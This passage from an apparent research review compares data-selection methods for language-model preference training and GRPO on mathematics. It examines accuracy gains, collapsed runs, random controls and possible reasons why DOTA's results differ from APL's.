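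Gemma-2B also gives the strongest evidence for active selection. On harmlessness questions with the Beaver judge, random selection changed accuracy by −9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. APL changed it by +0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With DeBERTa, the average changes were −12.4 for random selection and −0.4 for APL. The large standard deviation for random selection with Beaver suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't. The figures fit two runs that lost about 0.4 points each and one that lost 28. APL seems to have avoided pairs that would have caused a collapse.

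APL didn't reliably prevent collapsed runs. On UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge lost 9.4 points on average with APL and gained 1.1 with random selection. The standard deviation of the accuracy change exceeds 10 points in six of the 27 settings with random selection and in three with APL. If each of these contains one collapsed run, then 6 of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and 3 of 81 with APL, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A better judge is a safer remedy, since no setting with a GPT-5 judge shows a collapse under either method.

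### Problems with a predicted success rate near one half

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tests selection on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its method, like the bandit methods for GRPO described earlier, favours problems with a success rate near 50 percent. For each training step, the method draws 24 candidate problems. A small regression model uses the target model's internal activations to predict its success rate on each problem before it writes any answers. The target model then trains on the 6 problems with predicted success rates closest to 50 percent and on 2 others chosen at random.

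All methods got the same number of generated tokens. Selection raised accuracy on held-out problems by 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B, across 54 runs, and by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, across 60 runs. At equal training time, including the time to score the candidates, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B showed no significant gain with the same problems.

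The selection method also goes through the problem set three times as fast as ordinary GRPO, because it draws 24 problems for every 8 it uses. That could help even if its choices were no better than random. The control therefore draws the same 24 candidates and trains on 8 chosen at random. The next table gives accuracy relative to ordinary GRPO, in points.

| Model | Runs per method | Selected problems | Random choice among the candidates |
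|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The random control did not beat ordinary GRPO by more than chance could explain, so most of the gain on the first two models comes from which problems the method chose. On Qwen3-0.6B, the first six runs did not settle whether selection beat the control. The experimenters then specified a new test in advance and used twelve fresh runs, rather than adding runs until the result became significant. Selection won by 1.7 points in the new test. On Qwen3-1.7B, selection seemed to gain 1.0 point over six runs, but the gain disappeared in eighteen fresh ones. The DOTA and APL experiments averaged three runs, which is too few to reliably detect effects this small.

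Selection helped mainly when the candidates were too hard for the model on average. It produced a significant gain in four of the five settings where average predicted success was below 50 percent, and in none of the seven where it was above. Lowering the target success rate from 50 to 25 percent, which favours harder problems, removed the gain on both models. PFP also favours pairs that the model gets wrong, so DOTA might have the same problem. The comparison is imperfect, because a GRPO problem that the model always fails provides no training signal, while a hard preference question still has a chosen and a rejected answer.

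A simpler method predicted each problem's success from the recent average for its difficulty level. This is similar to a bandit that uses clusters as arms and tracks each cluster's average, with the three difficulty levels as the clusters. The method gained 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, while individual predictions gained 1.7 points on the same two models. Groups this coarse may hide the differences between problems that matter, although DOTA kept most of its lead with only five clusters.

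Selection mostly helps the model improve sooner. In a study with a stricter answer check, selection led ordinary GRPO by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B at the normal budget, but by only 0.5 at twice the budget. Doubling ordinary GRPO's learning rate also closed the gap at the normal budget. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a learning rate that started at twice the usual value and then declined brought ordinary GRPO within 0.5 points of selection. Better tuning could therefore provide part of the benefit of selection without extra compute.

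### What could explain DOTA's larger gain

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | DOTA | OPTune | APL | GRPO selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | High PFP | Low reward-model score | High entropy, large margin | Predicted success near 50% |
| Selection | Before generation | Before generation | After generation | Before generation |
| Weights trained | Probably all | Probably all | LoRA | All |
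| Budget | 30% of the pool per iteration | 30% to 70% of answers renewed, training on all pairs | Same number of pairs as random selection | Same number of tokens as ordinary GRPO |
| Evaluation | Fixed answers and judges | Judges, people, four benchmarks | Win rate and seven benchmarks | Held-out mathematics |

The model and the data are unlikely to be the main reason DOTA's and APL's results differ. Both experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on HH-RLHF questions with a reward model from the Skywork V2 family. In this setup, the closest match between the two studies, APL's win rate was 0.6 points above random selection on harmlessness and 2.0 points above it on helpfulness, both within the spread between runs. APL's benchmark accuracy was about 1 point lower than random selection's. DOTA beat uniform selection by 2.7 points on objective tasks and 3.7 on open-ended ones, so strong pretraining alone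 can't explain why APL failed.

When selection happens doesn't explain the difference in accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues ranked all the pairs by PFP after generation, and the resulting models were about as accurate as DOTA's.

The choice of score is a stronger candidate for explaining the disagreement, because the GRPO experiments show that changing only the target of a selection rule can remove its gain. But none of the four experiments ranks pairs by both PFP and APL's scores in the same training loop, so this explanation is untested.

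Using LoRA may also matter, though this is untested. It trains so few parameters that the results could depend less on which pairs the model sees. The DOTA operation counts fit full training better than LoRA. For Qwen-3-4B, generation and scoring should account for 43 percent of the operations with full training and about 50 percent with LoRA, and the reported totals give an estimate of 42 percent. Comparing both kinds of training on the same selected pairs would show whether the difference matters.

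OPTune's random control trains on all 48,000 questions and differs from OPTune only in which answers are new, so choosing at random can do little harm. DOTA's uniform baseline trains on only 30 percent of the pool in each iteration. This difference could make selection look more valuable in DOTA's setup. It could also give DOTA a head start like the one in the GRPO experiments, since training on the full pool raised accuracy to about DOTA's level. Running uniform selection with a higher learning rate, or for more passes over the same pairs, would show how much of DOTA's lead remains.

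The benchmarks may also matter. The seven used for APL check which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability. Most of DOTA's gains are on tests where the model has to write out a solution, such as GSM8K and MATH, and preference training can improve these solutions without changing multiple-choice accuracy. The code and trained models from *Random Is Hard to Beat* are public, so anyone could test the models on GSM8K and MATH without training anything. Adding PFP to the same code would test the score with the same models, questions, judges and training method.
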